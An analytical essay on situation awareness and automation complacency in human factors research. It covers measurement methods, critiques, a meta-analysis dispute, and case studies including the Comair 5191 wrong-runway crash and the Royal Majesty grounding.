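Richard Pew, an American engineering psychologist, assessed SAGAT at a 1995 conference whose proceedings Garland and Endsley edited as *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*. He liked that it forces researchers to decide beforehand what an operator needs to know. But because the computer picks its questions at random, he thought the method was good for measuring overall awareness but could not show what someone knew at one critical moment, which is what an accident investigator usually wants to know.

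Pew also described two worries about SAGAT. Freezing the simulation might disrupt people's work, and people who expect questions might prepare for them. A rival method, the Situation Present Assessment Technique (SPAM), avoids the freeze. The researcher asks questions while the operator works with the displays in view, and times the answers. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, Endsley (2021) concluded that SAGAT did not intrude on performance or rely too much on memory, whereas SPAM caused intrusion problems in 40% of the studies she examined.

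Other researchers infer awareness from what people do. In an experiment that Pew describes, Busquets and colleagues had pilots land a simulated aircraft at an airport with two runways. A second aircraft seemed to be heading for the other runway, then turned towards theirs, and the researchers timed how long each pilot took to avoid it. Pew regarded this as a very clear measure of awareness. However, a pilot who saw the aircraft at once might still react slowly because he hesitated over what to do. His reaction time is part of his performance, so, like the 1993 detection scores, it cannot explain that performance.

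### A name for several processes

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied how pilots work with cockpit automation, complained in 1991 that most people used the phrase "situation awareness" intuitively. *Situation Awareness and Team Performance* quotes their remark that "a commonly accepted definition is still missing". It also mentions a review of more than 200 aviation mishaps in which Hartel, Smith and Prince found lack of situation awareness to be the leading cause. Reviewers evidently counted this as a cause before researchers had agreed on what the term meant.

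Sarter and Woods returned to the problem with two colleagues in *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994), which treats situation awareness as a label for several processes, including shifting attention, forming expectations, imagining how events will unfold and planning for contingencies. One of their cases, from a heart operation, shows how much the label can leave out.

During the operation, the patient's blood pressure rose, and the physicians started a device that controlled the flow of a drug for lowering it. A closed valve blocked the tubing, so the device sounded an alarm. The physicians opened the valve and restarted the device, but someone had assembled it so that the drug ran freely. The device measured the flow by detecting drops, and a continuous stream has no drops, so it again indicated that nothing was flowing. By then the patient's blood pressure was falling,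 and the physicians switched the device off, but the drug kept running until the bag was empty.

The physicians lacked situation awareness by Endsley's definition, since they did not know that the drug was flowing. But the useful part of the explanation is that the device's sensor hid the chamber where they might have seen the stream, a metal shield hid the emptying bag, and the alarm was misleading. "Off" meant that the device had no power, not that the tube was closed. A hospital could change all of these things without first defining situation awareness.

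The physicians also treated the low blood pressure correctly without knowing that they were delivering the drug that caused it. The drugs they chose were well suited to counteract it, and the patient came to no lasting harm. People can therefore lack important knowledge and still perform well, which limits how closely any measure of awareness could predict performance.

Charles Billings objected to treating situation awareness as a cause. He had led NASA's 1976 report on the incident reporting system and, by Prinzel's account, had helped define complacency for its coding manual. According to the proceedings edited by Garland and Endsley, he told researchers at the 1995 conference that situation awareness was an abstraction and that a deficient abstraction doesn't cause anything. He suggested diverted attention, faulty spatial perception or too little time to gather data as possible causes.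 He still thought the concept useful for showing designers what an operator must know to stay in control.

Billings was drawing on Flach, who accepted situation awareness as a description but not as a cause. In a second paper, written for the conference, Flach warned against making it "yet another box in the processing stream", meaning one more stage in a diagram of the mind. He compared people and their surroundings to foxes and rabbits, whose numbers depend on each other, so neither population is simply the cause of the other. Similarly, what a pilot notices depends on what his display shows, which may depend on what he has chosen to display.

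But causal claims are still possible when influence runs in both directions. An ecologist can remove some foxes and count the rabbits a year later. A researcher can tell half of a group of pilots that a taxiway has closed and not tell the other half. If the pilots who were told make fewer wrong turns, knowing about the closure made a difference. Billings was right about the abstraction, but a person's ignorance of a particular fact can be a cause, and an investigator who names that fact tells us much more than one who says only that the pilot lost awareness.

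### What someone loses

Dekker objects to the word "loss". He argues that an operator's loss of situation awareness is only the difference between what she knew at the time and what investigators know now. They know how events ended, so they can pick out the few facts that turned out to matter and show that she missed them. Nobody knows everything about a situation, so investigators can find such a gap after any accident.

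He also asks what replaces awareness when someone loses it, since no one has an empty mind. An operator who missed one thing was attending to something else, or believed something that made the missed thing seem unimportant. In the heart operation, the physicians believed that the device was off, which explains why they looked elsewhere for the cause. The word "loss" suggests that there was no such belief or focus of attention to investigate.

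Pew's conference paper partly answers the charge of hindsight. He distinguished ideal awareness, which experts define at leisure or even after the event, from achievable awareness, which a person could have in practice with well-designed sources of information and ordinary human abilities. He thought it unfair to judge people against a goal they could not reach. By his account, a gap between ideal and achievable awareness is a matter for designers, while a gap between achievable and actual awareness may point to training or to differences between people.

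An investigator who judges operators by what they could have achieved avoids comparing them with someone who knows the outcome. But hindsight can still distort the investigator's view of what was achievable. The surest protection is to ask people who don't know the outcome, for example by showing other anaesthetists the same device with the same messages and seeing how many realise that the drug is flowing.

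### The wrong runway at Lexington

Dekker illustrates his case with Comair flight 5191, a regional jet that crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, on 27 August 2006. According to the NTSB's *Attempted Takeoff From Wrong Runway* (2007), the controller told the crew to use runway 22, but they lined up on runway 26. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit the airport fence, trees and the ground. The captain, the flight attendant and all 47 passengers died. AIN (2007), an aviation news outlet, reported that the crash happened about an hour before sunrise, with no moonlight, and that the first officer, the only survivor, could not remember it. Investigators therefore could not learn from either pilot which runway he thought he was on.

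Dekker says the safety board explained the accident by combining complacency with lost situation awareness, in the circular way he parodies in his dialogue, but the board's statement of probable cause does not support this. The NTSB (2007) found that the crew did not use the available cues to identify where they were while taxiing and did not check that they were on the correct runway before take-off. It listed as contributing factors the crew's "nonpertinent conversation during taxi, which resulted in loss of positional awareness", and the regulator's failure to require a specific clearance for every runway crossing.

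The statement doesn't mention complacency. The NTSB's coded findings describe the crew as "lost/disoriented" and "inattentive", which is closer to judging the pilots but still doesn't accuse them of complacency. Elsewhere Dekker cites Lexington as an example of lost situation awareness alone. That fits the record better, although the board mentioned only awareness of position, and did so as part of a contributing factor.

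The board's explanation also avoids circularity, because it attributed the loss of awareness to a conversation that the cockpit voice recorder had preserved independently of the crash. Its weak point is the word "resulted". Pilots sometimes chat while taxiing and still find the right runway, so the board needed a reason to think that these pilots would have found it if they had kept quiet. It could have compared how often crews make wrong turns with and without such conversation. The board's chairman explained much less when he announced that "poor human performance" had caused the accident.

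The Lexington crash also counts against part of Dekker's argument about hindsight. Runway numbers give the compass direction in tens of degrees, so runway 22 points to about 220 degrees and runway 26 to about 260. When the crew lined up on runway 26, their instruments would have shown a heading about 40 degrees off that of runway 22, the runway they had been told to use. If they believed they were on runway 22, the belief was false at the time, and anyone reading the instruments could have seen the discrepancy without knowing about the crash.

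Dekker's question about what was in the crew's minds is still the right one. They presumably thought they were on runway 22, and an explanation has to show why nothing corrected them. FLYING's *Preventing Wrong-Surface Airport Operations* shows that part of one taxiway was closed that day and another had a new name. A crew expecting the old layout could have mistaken a wrong turn for the right one. The proper route to runway 22 also crossed runway 26, so a separate clearance to cross it would have given them another chance to notice the error. These details suggest changes that an airport or a regulator could make, whereas "positional awareness" on its own suggests only that pilots should have more of it.

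To support his claim that the phrase has become a favourite explanation, Dekker writes that 85% of the reports Australia's transport safety investigators produced in 1996 mentioned lost situation awareness. He cites *Human Factors in Fatal Aircraft Accidents*, so the figure probably describes a set of fatal accidents and not everything the investigators examined that year. As he words it, the figure also counts reports that mention the phrase, not accidents that investigators attributed to lost situation awareness. A report could use the phrase and still explain in detail why the pilot did not know where he was. In another version of the same passage, Dekker writes only that "many reports" contain such references.

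### Two concepts compared

Complacency, in the researchers' sense, describes how often someone checks, while situation awareness describes what she knows as a result. The critics' charges therefore affect the two concepts differently.

| | Automation complacency | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Measure available before a failure | How often a person looks at or tests the system | Answers to questions during a frozen simulation |
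| Stated parts | None in the older definition; a monitoring shortfall and its effect in the 2010 one | Perception, understanding and projection |
| Main prediction | People who check less will miss more failures | People who know more will perform better |
| Implied standard | How often the operator should have checked | What the operator should have known |
| Moral charge | She did not care enough to check | She failed in a duty to know |

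Researchers can question people about their situation awareness before anything goes wrong. This weakens the parallel with complacency less than it seems to, because researchers can also measure monitoring before a failure, as Bagheri and Jamieson did by recording the gaps between participants' looks at the gauges. SAGAT's real advantage is that researchers can check an answer about an aircraft's height against the simulator's record, whereas no record can show whether looking at a gauge every 20 seconds is often enough.

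The choice of questions still sets a standard for what the operator should know. A controller may not know the altitude of an aircraft that is about to leave her airspace, because she has rightly stopped following it. Scoring her answer as an error assumes that she ought to have known. Researchers can deal with this by agreeing beforehand which facts matter at each point in the task, but that is a judgment about the work, which the simulator cannot supply.

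The two terms are much more alike in accident investigations. Investigators could not pause the flight at Lexington to ask the pilots which runway they were approaching. To write that a crew had lost awareness, investigators must reconstruct what the crew knew from their words and actions, just as they must reconstruct how often an operator checked. Endsley's experiments show that awareness can be measured independently of an accident, but not that any particular investigator has measured it that way.

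Calling someone complacent also implies that she is at fault, at least in ordinary English, whereas someone can be unaware of a danger through no fault of her own. Lawyers have nevertheless used loss of situation awareness as grounds for blaming operators.

### How well awareness predicts performance

If situation awareness is worth measuring, people who score higher should perform better. The main dispute is over how much better. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, cite Endsley's 2021 review of 243 studies and report that objective measures of awareness predicted performance in 89% of studies, with a mean correlation of 0.46.

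*Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) re-examined the part of that review on performance, for which Endsley had listed 46 published papers, not 243. The 38 usable papers reported 241 correlations between awareness and performance. The average of all 241 was 0.29, which means that awareness shares about 8% of its variation with performance, compared with 21% for a correlation of 0.46.

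The two averages differ mainly because Endsley left out the weak results. For each paper, she averaged only the positive correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so, meaning chance alone would seldom produce ones that large. Of the 241 correlations, 124 were not significant, so a rule like this discards about half of them.

Small samples make the problem worse. The typical study had 24 participants, and at that size a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to pass even the looser of Endsley's two thresholds. Even if awareness had nothing to do with performance, a few studies would find correlations above 0.27 by chance, and the average of those alone would also be above 0.27. Her method therefore could not have produced a low average from studies of this size.

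The figure of 89% has a similar weakness. Endsley gave a paper full marks for prediction if it contained at least one significant result, however many others failed. Bakdash and colleagues calculated how often studies would pass this test if the true correlation were 0.29. In a study of 24 people, a single correlation would be significant 41% of the time, but at least one of three, the typical number, would be significant 79% of the time. Most studies would therefore count as successes even if the relationship were modest. Bakdash and colleagues note that Endsley also used the rule to judge whether measures of awareness can detect the effects of training or expertise.

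Endsley defended her selection by pointing out that not all awareness is relevant to all performance. Endsley and Sasangohar similarly object that Bakdash and colleagues ignored the logical links between particular kinds of awareness and particular kinds of performance. The principle is reasonable. Knowing his fuel level should help a pilot decide when to land, but there is no reason for it to improve his steering, and averaging the two relationships would understate the first.

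Endsley used statistical significance to decide which relationships were relevant, so she kept correlations that supported the theory and dropped those that did not. Investigators do something similar when, after an accident, they set the required rate of checking at whatever would have prevented it. People who had not seen the results could avoid this problem by matching each question about awareness with the tasks it ought to affect. An average correlation close to 0.46 for the matched pairs would be good support for Endsley's figure.

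Bakdash and colleagues acknowledge that the lower estimate has its own problems. They did not search for new studies, and they kept ten papers that had wrongly treated repeated measurements of the same people as coming from different people. They also found 139 results that researchers had clearly calculated but reported only as not significant, or not at all. Including those would probably have lowered the average further.

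Several of the same researchers later did a more systematic review of 678 correlations between situation awareness and performance, drawn from 77 papers, and found an average of 0.26. The correlation in any one case could plausibly fall anywhere between −0.15 and 0.60, so the average is a poor guide to a particular job. An airline that wanted to know whether a new display would prevent mistakes would need to measure the mistakes, because better awareness scores might not mean fewer of them. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a newer analysis of 265 results from 87 studies, again found a moderate positive relationship with task performance.

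### The exchange since 2024

The argument became part of a wider quarrel about the state of the field when Joost de Winter and Yke Bauke Eisma (2024), who work on robotics at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, claimed in *Ergonomics & Human factors* that human factors science was losing credibility. They listed complacency, human error, workload and situation awareness among the field's typical terms, and argued that workload and situation awareness in particular were inconsistent and predicted little. They complained that researchers had turned measurements of whether an operator understands what is going on around her into a theoretical entity that seemed more coherent than it was. They had no objection to the measurements themselves.

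Endsley and Sasangohar accused de Winter and Eisma of cherry-picking. They described Dekker and Hollnagel's 2004 paper as a critique of situation awareness that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had "thoroughly debunked" in 2008. "Thoroughly debunked" is too strong, because in 2008 Parasuraman and his colleagues defended situation awareness but not complacency, the 2004 paper's main example. De Winter and Eisma also mentioned the 2004 paper only as an earlier criticism. They based their claim that situation awareness predicts performance only moderately on work by Bakdash and colleagues, which appeared long after 2008.

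The two sides also disagreed about whether laboratory warnings had come true on the road. De Winter and Eisma cited research in which drivers using Tesla's automation stayed "functionally vigilant", and interviews and observations in which some drivers seemed more attentive and less tired. They saw no sign of a significant increase in fatal accidents. Endsley and Sasangohar pointed to recalls and documented deaths. They replied that American law does not require carmakers to publish detailed accident data, and that nobody had data accurately comparing accident rates with and without Tesla's automation in similar conditions. If so, neither side could show that the automation had made driving safer or more dangerous. The missing data are crashes per mile on similar roads, which can be counted without measuring awareness or complacency.

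In *Ergonomics and human factors*, de Winter and Eisma (2025) replied to ten commentaries and conceded that measures of situation awareness predict performance. They accepted the average correlation of 0.26 and thought it might approach 0.50 under ideal conditions, such as many repeated trials. But they denied that this made the construct valid. People's ratings of their own workload, confidence or ability nearly always correlate with performance at 0.2 to 0.5, so a similar result for situation awareness doesn't show that it is something distinct.

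This comparison fits some measures of situation awareness better than others. A pilot may rate her awareness as low because she knows she has just flown badly, in which case her performance produced the rating. That seems less likely with a SAGAT question about another aircraft's height, because the simulator's record determines the right answer. However, de Winter and Eisma note that a single self-rating seems to predict performance about as well as SAGAT, even though SAGAT's scoring is more objective.

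They proposed testing whether low situation awareness differs from being distracted, being forgetful or believing that one could have done a better job. Researchers could measure each of these in several ways in the same group of people. If situation awareness is distinct, its measures should agree more closely with one another than with measures of distraction or memory. Including the rate of checking in the same study would show whether complacency and low awareness are separate problems or two names for the same problem.

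De Winter and Eisma also suggested that AI methods could now predict performance from large amounts of data without explanatory constructs. Such predictions might help an employer who only wants to know which operators will struggle, but not an investigator who wants to know why the pilots at Lexington turned onto the wrong runway, because a prediction can be accurate without identifying anything the airport could change.

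According to de Winter and Eisma, some of the other commentators defended the constructs as valid but sometimes misapplied, while others agreed that the constructs' theoretical foundations were weak. One commentator appears in both groups. Salmon (2025), in *As some things fade, others amplify*, agreed with some of de Winter and Eisma's points, rejected others and thought that some were incomplete.

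*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) combines 14 earlier reviews, which describe 38 tools. It finds limited evidence that most of them measure what they should. SAGAT has the most extensive support and may be the best current choice, though there are concerns about how easy it is to use. It requires freezing a simulation, which is practical in a laboratory or training centre but impossible while a crew is operating a real aircraft.

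## What a mechanistic explanation would have to specify

An investigator who gives up the word "complacent" still has to explain why an operator missed a failure. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), a philosophy of science paper on explanation in fields such as biology, defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly bring about a change from a starting condition to an end condition. In one of the paper's examples, a nerve cell signals to another by releasing molecules, which drift across the gap between the cells, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its electrical state. The cells, molecules and receptors are the entities, and the releasing, drifting and binding are the activities. Organisation matters because the cells must be close together and the steps must happen in the right order.

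Machamer and colleagues represent a mechanism as A → B → C, where each arrow stands for an activity. If nobody can name the activity, the explanation has a gap. "The crew were complacent, so they missed the warning" has this gap. Machamer and colleagues also borrow the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's point that "cause" is a very general word and explains little until someone replaces it with a more specific verb, such as push, burn or carry. Explaining a missed warning likewise requires naming a specific activity, such as reading one number on a screen and skipping another.

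Their account covers molecular biology and neurobiology, and they leave open whether it extends to thinking and social life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, philosophers who take this approach have generally not tried to state exact conditions for being a mechanism. So their definitions don't settle what an explanation of a missed failure must contain, but requiring parts, activities and an order narrows it down a good deal.

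A detailed chain of steps can still be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a common-sense test: if one thing causes another, changing the first in the right way should change the second. A falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing the needle down by hand does not bring any. "In the right way" matters because a hospital that gives its staff better screens and lighter workloads on the same day can't tell which change reduced their mistakes.

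Woodward (1997), in *Explanation Invariance Intervention*, adds that an explanatory relation should be invariant, meaning that it holds while various other things change. If people catch more failures when they look at a display more often, a researcher should check whether this still holds with a different display or a busier operator.

Either test is hard to apply to complacency in its older sense of self-satisfaction. An employer could put up posters warning against it, but if staff then caught more failures, nobody would know whether the posters had made them less pleased with themselves or more afraid of their manager.

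### What goes into a decision to check

A pharmacist who supervises a machine that fills pill bottles can check a bottle by looking at a picture of the pill on a screen, weighing the bottle, or opening it and looking inside. The picture comes from the machine's database, so it shows the correct pill whatever the bottle contains. Weighing the bottle would reveal a missing pill but not a wrong pill of the same weight. To explain why she let a wrong pill through, an investigator must first establish what she could have learned from each check. Counting her checks means little without this, because she would never find a wrong pill by looking at the picture, however often she looked.

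The investigator also needs to know how long each check takes. Opening and resealing a bottle might take a minute, and weighing it ten seconds. He can time both without asking about her state of mind.

Whether a minute is a lot for the pharmacist depends on what else she has to do, and competing tasks made a large difference in the 1993 experiments. Rewards also matter. If her manager counts bottles filled per hour but not errors caught, checking lowers her measured performance. Instructions may matter too, and a researcher could test this by repeating Thackray and Touchstone's 1989 experiment and telling only half the students that catching the aid's misses was important.

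The explanation would also have to specify the operator's experience of the machine, which may differ from the machine's actual record. If a patient swallows a wrong pill and never reports it, the operator will remember that bottle as a success. Colleagues, training and the manufacturer's claims may also have shaped her expectations before she saw the machine work.

To predict what she will do from these facts, the investigator also needs a rule for how they affect when she checks a bottle. One pharmacist might open every tenth bottle, another might open bottles whenever the phone is quiet, and a third might start only after a complaint. All three could have the same machine, workload and expectations, but their records would differ. Without a rule, a list of influences can be made to fit almost any record. Researchers have proposed several rules for how people monitor, but a simple invented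 one is enough to show what a rule adds.

### An illustration with numbers

The numbers here are invented. Suppose that opening a bottle takes the pharmacist 1 unit of effort, that letting a wrong pill through is as bad as spending 50 units, and that opening a bottle always reveals a wrong pill if there is one. Suppose too that she eventually learns whether each bottle, opened or not, held a wrong pill. She opens a bottle whenever the harm she expects from leaving it closed is greater than the effort of opening it.

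Before she has seen the machine work, she considers every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of *n* good bottles in a row is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so each good bottle makes the high rates less plausible. Averaging the possible rates, weighted by how well each fits what she has seen, gives an estimated chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that the next bottle is wrong. Her estimate starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/10 after eight good bottles.

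Her average loss from leaving a bottle closed is 50 times this chance, so checking is worthwhile as long as the chance is above 1/50. After 48 good bottles it is 1/50, and she has no reason to prefer either choice. After 49 it is 1/51, and checking is no longer worthwhile. She will therefore catch a wrong pill in any of the first 48 bottles but miss one in the fiftieth.

Suppose the fiftieth bottle is wrong and a patient brings it back. The estimate for *s* failures in *N* bottles is (*s* + 1)/(*N* + 2), which is now 2/52, or about 3.8%. She would lose 1.9 units on average by leaving the next bottle closed, so checking is worthwhile again. It stays worthwhile until she has seen another 49 good bottles.

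The rule also predicts how changes at the pharmacy would affect her checking. If clear bottles halved the effort of checking, she would continue until she had seen 99 good bottles in a row instead of 49. If checking took twice as much effort, she would stop after 24. If her employer convinced her on her first day that the machine had already filled a hundred bottles correctly, her estimated chance of an error would start at 1/102, and she would never check.

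"She became complacent" is compatible with her stopping after ten bottles or after a thousand, and doesn't predict how clear bottles would affect her behaviour. Someone who used the word might well expect a returned bottle to make her more careful, but couldn't work out how long that would last. The rule also doesn't require her to feel satisfied, since an anxious pharmacist with the same costs and estimate would stop at the same bottle.

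Real pharmacists don't do these sums, and the rule may be wrong, but it is specific enough for experiments to show where it is wrong. For example, a rule that only counts failures can't explain the 1993 result. It would predict that participants whose automation alternated between high and low reliability would detect more failures than one of the other two groups and fewer than the other, but they detected far more than either.

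Bagheri and Jamieson's results fit the rule better, perhaps because participants whose automation was consistently unreliable saw enough failures to keep checking. Anyone who trusts the 1993 result more would have to amend the rule, for example by adding that people check more after noticing a change in how often the machine fails.

### From looking to noticing

In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) studied experienced controllers in a simulation of a future system in which pilots and controllers would share decisions. An automated aid warned the controllers of conflicts, meaning aircraft on course to come too close together. When the aid was imperfect, controllers were worse at detecting a particular conflict than when they worked without the aid. Those who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less.

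This result identifies an activity that the word "complacency" leaves unspecified, because the researchers measured looking separately from missed conflicts. But they varied the aid, not the amount of looking, so the link between fewer looks and missed conflicts is still a correlation. A controller who had lost track of the traffic for some other reason might both look less and miss more. A researcher could test whether looking less causes misses by having the screen prompt half of the controllers to scan the radar at set times, then comparing how many conflicts each group caught.

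In 1997 Duley and colleagues laid the automated engine display directly over the tracking task, where participants had to keep looking anyway, so looking at the display took almost no extra effort. Participants still missed failures of the automation.

The pharmacist's rule can't explain this. If looking takes almost no effort, then under the rule she should look every time, and since the rule assumes that a check always catches a failure, she should never miss one. Changing the effort involved or her expectations does not solve the problem. At least for participants in this experiment, the assumption that looking is enough to catch a failure must be wrong.

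An explanation therefore needs to treat noticing as a separate step from looking. A cook who looks at the oven clock to see whether the timer is running may not be able to say afterwards what time it was. Someone who looks at a screen to keep a cursor on target may not take in a gauge in the same place. A NASA report on pilots makes a similar distinction in a section title, "Monitoring is Sense-making, not Scanning".

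An operator's chance of dealing with a failure is then the product of four chances, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

*P*(deals with it) = *P*(looks in time) × *P*(the source shows it) × *P*(notices it) × *P*(acts on it)

Suppose an operator looks at the display in time for 90% of failures, the display always shows the failure, she notices it half the times she looks, and she always acts on what she notices. She will deal with 45% of failures. Looking in time for every failure would raise this to only 50%, so her employer can gain very little by telling her to look more often, and could gain much more by making the display more conspicuous.

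Each check is also less valuable if people miss some of the errors they look at. If the pharmacist spotted only half of the wrong pills in the bottles she opened, checking would stop being worthwhile after 24 good bottles instead of 49. Poor displays could therefore discourage people from looking at them, though the arithmetic alone does not show that this happens.

Duley and colleagues' result also shows why Woodward's idea of invariance is useful. Controllers who looked less also missed more, but putting the display where people already looked did not stop them missing failures. The link between looking and detecting therefore depends on something else, probably what the person is looking for. An explanation has to include that factor before anyone can use it to redesign a screen.

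### Measuring the steps before anything fails

Each of the four chances needs evidence other than the miss, or the explanation will be as circular as the one in Dekker's dialogue. Eye tracking can supply some of that evidence. Drawing on a broad review of eye-tracking studies in aviation, Mumaw describes several measures, including the percentage of task time that pilots spend looking at each display and how long each look lasts.

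To explain missed warnings, a researcher needs to know the gaps between a pilot's looks at a display as well as the percentage of time spent looking. Suppose two pilots each spend 30 of every 100 seconds looking at the same display. One looks for 30 seconds and then looks away for 70. The other takes thirty one-second looks, with gaps of just over two seconds. If a warning stays on for ten seconds, the first pilot can easily miss all of it, but the second will look at the display several times while it is on.

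To measure noticing, which eye tracking does not capture, a researcher could use Endsley's frozen simulations, or change something harmless on the screen and see whether the operator mentions it. The rules operators use to decide when to check are harder to observe, but a researcher can infer them from one set of sessions and test them on another.

The explanation should then predict which failures the operator will catch, and roughly when. Predicting only that people will miss some failures is too easy, because they always do. The pharmacist's rule would be doubtful if most people stopped checking after five bottles, or still checked just as often after two hundred. Predictions about the kind of failure are also useful. For instance, operators who have learned to wait for an alarm should catch failures that set it off and miss those that don't, however long they have worked with the machine.

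### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board when it ran onto a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers thought the ship was in the shipping lanes, about 17 miles from its actual position. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) gives enough detail to examine each step of an explanation.

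About 52 minutes after departure, the antenna cable for the ship's GPS receiver came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using the ship's speed and heading. The estimate did not allow for the wind and sea, which slowly pushed the ship west. The autopilot kept steering by the estimated positions for more than 33 hours.

The receiver signalled the change by chirping for about a second, like a wristwatch, and from then on displayed the letters SOL and DR, meaning that it had no satellite solution and was using dead reckoning. The screen was about three inches high and stood in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat. The letters were much smaller than the rest of the information, and the coordinates looked the same as before. The receiver also had a switch for a louder external alarm, but the installer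 had not connected one.

The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read that mark. The manufacturer had expected a receiver without satellite data to send blank fields or an unchanging position. Nothing changed on the console as a result, and the map on the radar screen continued to show the ship on its planned route.

The officers and the captain made or relied on several checks during the voyage, but most of those checks depended on the receiver that had failed.

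| Check | Where the information came from | Could it reveal the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly positions on the paper chart | The GPS receiver's coordinates | No |
| Ship's place on the console map | The GPS receiver's coordinates | No |
| Autopilot's position alarm | The GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate, both using the same compass and speed log | No |
| SOL and DR on the GPS screen | The receiver's own status | Yes, in small letters |
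| Loran-C, a separate navigation receiver | Radio stations on land | Yes |
| Buoys, shore lights and the colour of the water | What the officers and lookouts could see | Yes |
| Depth alarm | An echo sounder | Yes at its usual setting of 3 metres, but it was at 0 |

The position alarm went off only if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate were more than 200 metres apart. Once the receiver had switched to dead reckoning, both positions came from essentially the same calculation, using the same inputs. They drifted away from the true position together, so the alarm stayed silent.

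The company told its officers to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes, but did not say how. The captain required them to plot it every hour. If plotting was their only check, they fell short of the company's standard, but plotting every 30 minutes would only have given them more wrong positions. This is a problem for the working definition in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which requires that a shortfall in monitoring affect performance. Plotting too seldom did not affect performance, but failing to compare the GPS with an independent source did.

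### Where the officers' checks failed

If the officers kept to the hourly rule, they read coordinates from the GPS screen more than thirty times while it was displaying SOL and DR. All of them testified that they did not see these letters, although they knew what the letters meant. The NTSB concluded that they had apparently read the numbers without attending to the messages. So they looked at the right screen while it was showing the failure but did not notice it, as presumably also happened in Duley and colleagues' experiment.

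Competing tasks explain little here. The weather was good, the sea was calm, and the officer on the last watch had two lookouts to help him. The 1993 experiment, which the board cited as evidence that people monitor automation poorly, is therefore a weak guide to this case.

The time and effort of checking don't explain much either. The bridge rules discouraged long visits to the chart room, which would have made it harder to watch the receivers continuously. But the officers already went there to plot positions, and the Loran-C receiver was there too. Comparing the GPS and Loran-C positions might have taken a minute. Suppose the GPS failed only once in three years, or about 26,000 hours, and only one failure in ten led to a $7 million grounding. The expected loss would still be about $27 for every hour without a comparison. That is probably more than a minute of an officer's time was worth,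 so by the pharmacist's rule the officers should have compared the positions.

The crew's experience of earlier failures may explain why they relied on the position alarm alone. The GPS signal had sometimes become unreliable before, when something blocked the antenna's view of the satellites. The map on the radar screen then jumped about, and the alarm usually sounded. Officers could easily have concluded from this that GPS trouble would be obvious. The NTSB called the result a primary/backup inversion, Wiener and Curry's term, because the letters on the receiver should have been the main sign of trouble and the alarm the backup. The board compared this to the Detroit crash, where it thought the crew had relied on the warning system instead of checking the flaps.

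Unlike the label "complacent", this explanation predicts that the same officers will respond promptly to a GPS failure that makes the map jump but miss one that leaves it steady. Someone could test this in a ship simulator with officers from similar vessels.

The board also suggested that more than three years of reliable service might have persuaded the officers that they no longer needed a second source. This may be true of the chief officer, who had joined the ship in 1992. It applies much less well to the second officer, who was on watch when the ship ran aground. He had joined on 1 May and had stood watches alone for only about three weeks, so he had not slowly grown complacent over years of trouble-free operation. If he trusted the GPS because of its long record, he must have learned of that record from his colleagues or picked up their habits.

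The officers' accounts of their own checks are also uncertain evidence. The chief officer testified that he had compared the GPS with Loran-C at 5 pm and 6 pm on the day of the grounding, and that Loran-C put the ship about a mile southeast of the GPS position. If the ship had drifted at a steady rate, it was already about 14 miles off course by 5 pm, and Loran-C should have put it well to the west of the GPS position. The board found no evidence that the Loran-C receiver was faulty, and concluded that the officers had not been making deliberate comparisons. Investigators knew when the GPS had failed because a printer on the bridge had recorded impossible courses from that time on, but they had no such record of anyone looking at Loran-C.

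### Evidence that nobody had to look for

The captain did not act as if he were at ease with his ship's automation. On the last evening, he visited the bridge three times and telephoned three times, mostly to ask about buoys. Sighting a buoy should have provided an independent check on the GPS. But the chief officer had identified the first buoy from a radar echo that appeared about when and where the GPS led him to expect it. He couldn't see the buoy itself because of the setting sun, and it probably marked a wreck about 15 miles from the buoy he was looking for. The radar was independent of the GPS, but he relied on the GPS to interpret the echo.

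The second officer told the captain that he had seen the next buoy, but he had not. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. Lookouts had already reported a yellow light and several high red lights, and they later reported blue and white water ahead. He acknowledged the reports but did not act on them. He would have seen Nantucket on his radar if he had switched its range from 6 miles to 12.

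An explanation of this has to specify how he weighed the lookouts' evidence against the map. A rule about when to check is not enough, because the lookouts brought him the evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that he began his watch thinking the chance that the ship was far off course was one in a thousand. Suppose also that lookouts on a ship in the shipping lanes would report strange red lights on one night in fifty, but would always see them from where the ship actually was. That report should have raised the chance to about 5%. If a ship on course fails to find the buoy one time in twenty, and a ship this far off always fails, the missing buoy should then have raised it to about 50%.

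So even great confidence in the GPS would not justify ignoring both signs, unless he thought they were much more common on a normal voyage than assumed here. He may have explained each one away separately and never put them together, or he may have been unwilling to admit that he was unsure. A simulator could help distinguish these possibilities. If officers who received all the reports together on one screen increased the radar range more often than officers who received them one at a time, that would suggest that combining the evidence is the difficult step.

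The NTSB named the watch officers' "overreliance" on automation as part of the probable cause, along with poor training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act. On its own, "overreliance" would face much the same objections as "complacency", since it implies a correct amount of reliance without specifying that amount. But the board also identified changes that would probably have prevented the grounding, such as an autopilot that compared the GPS with Loran-C, or an external alarm that kept sounding until someone silenced it.

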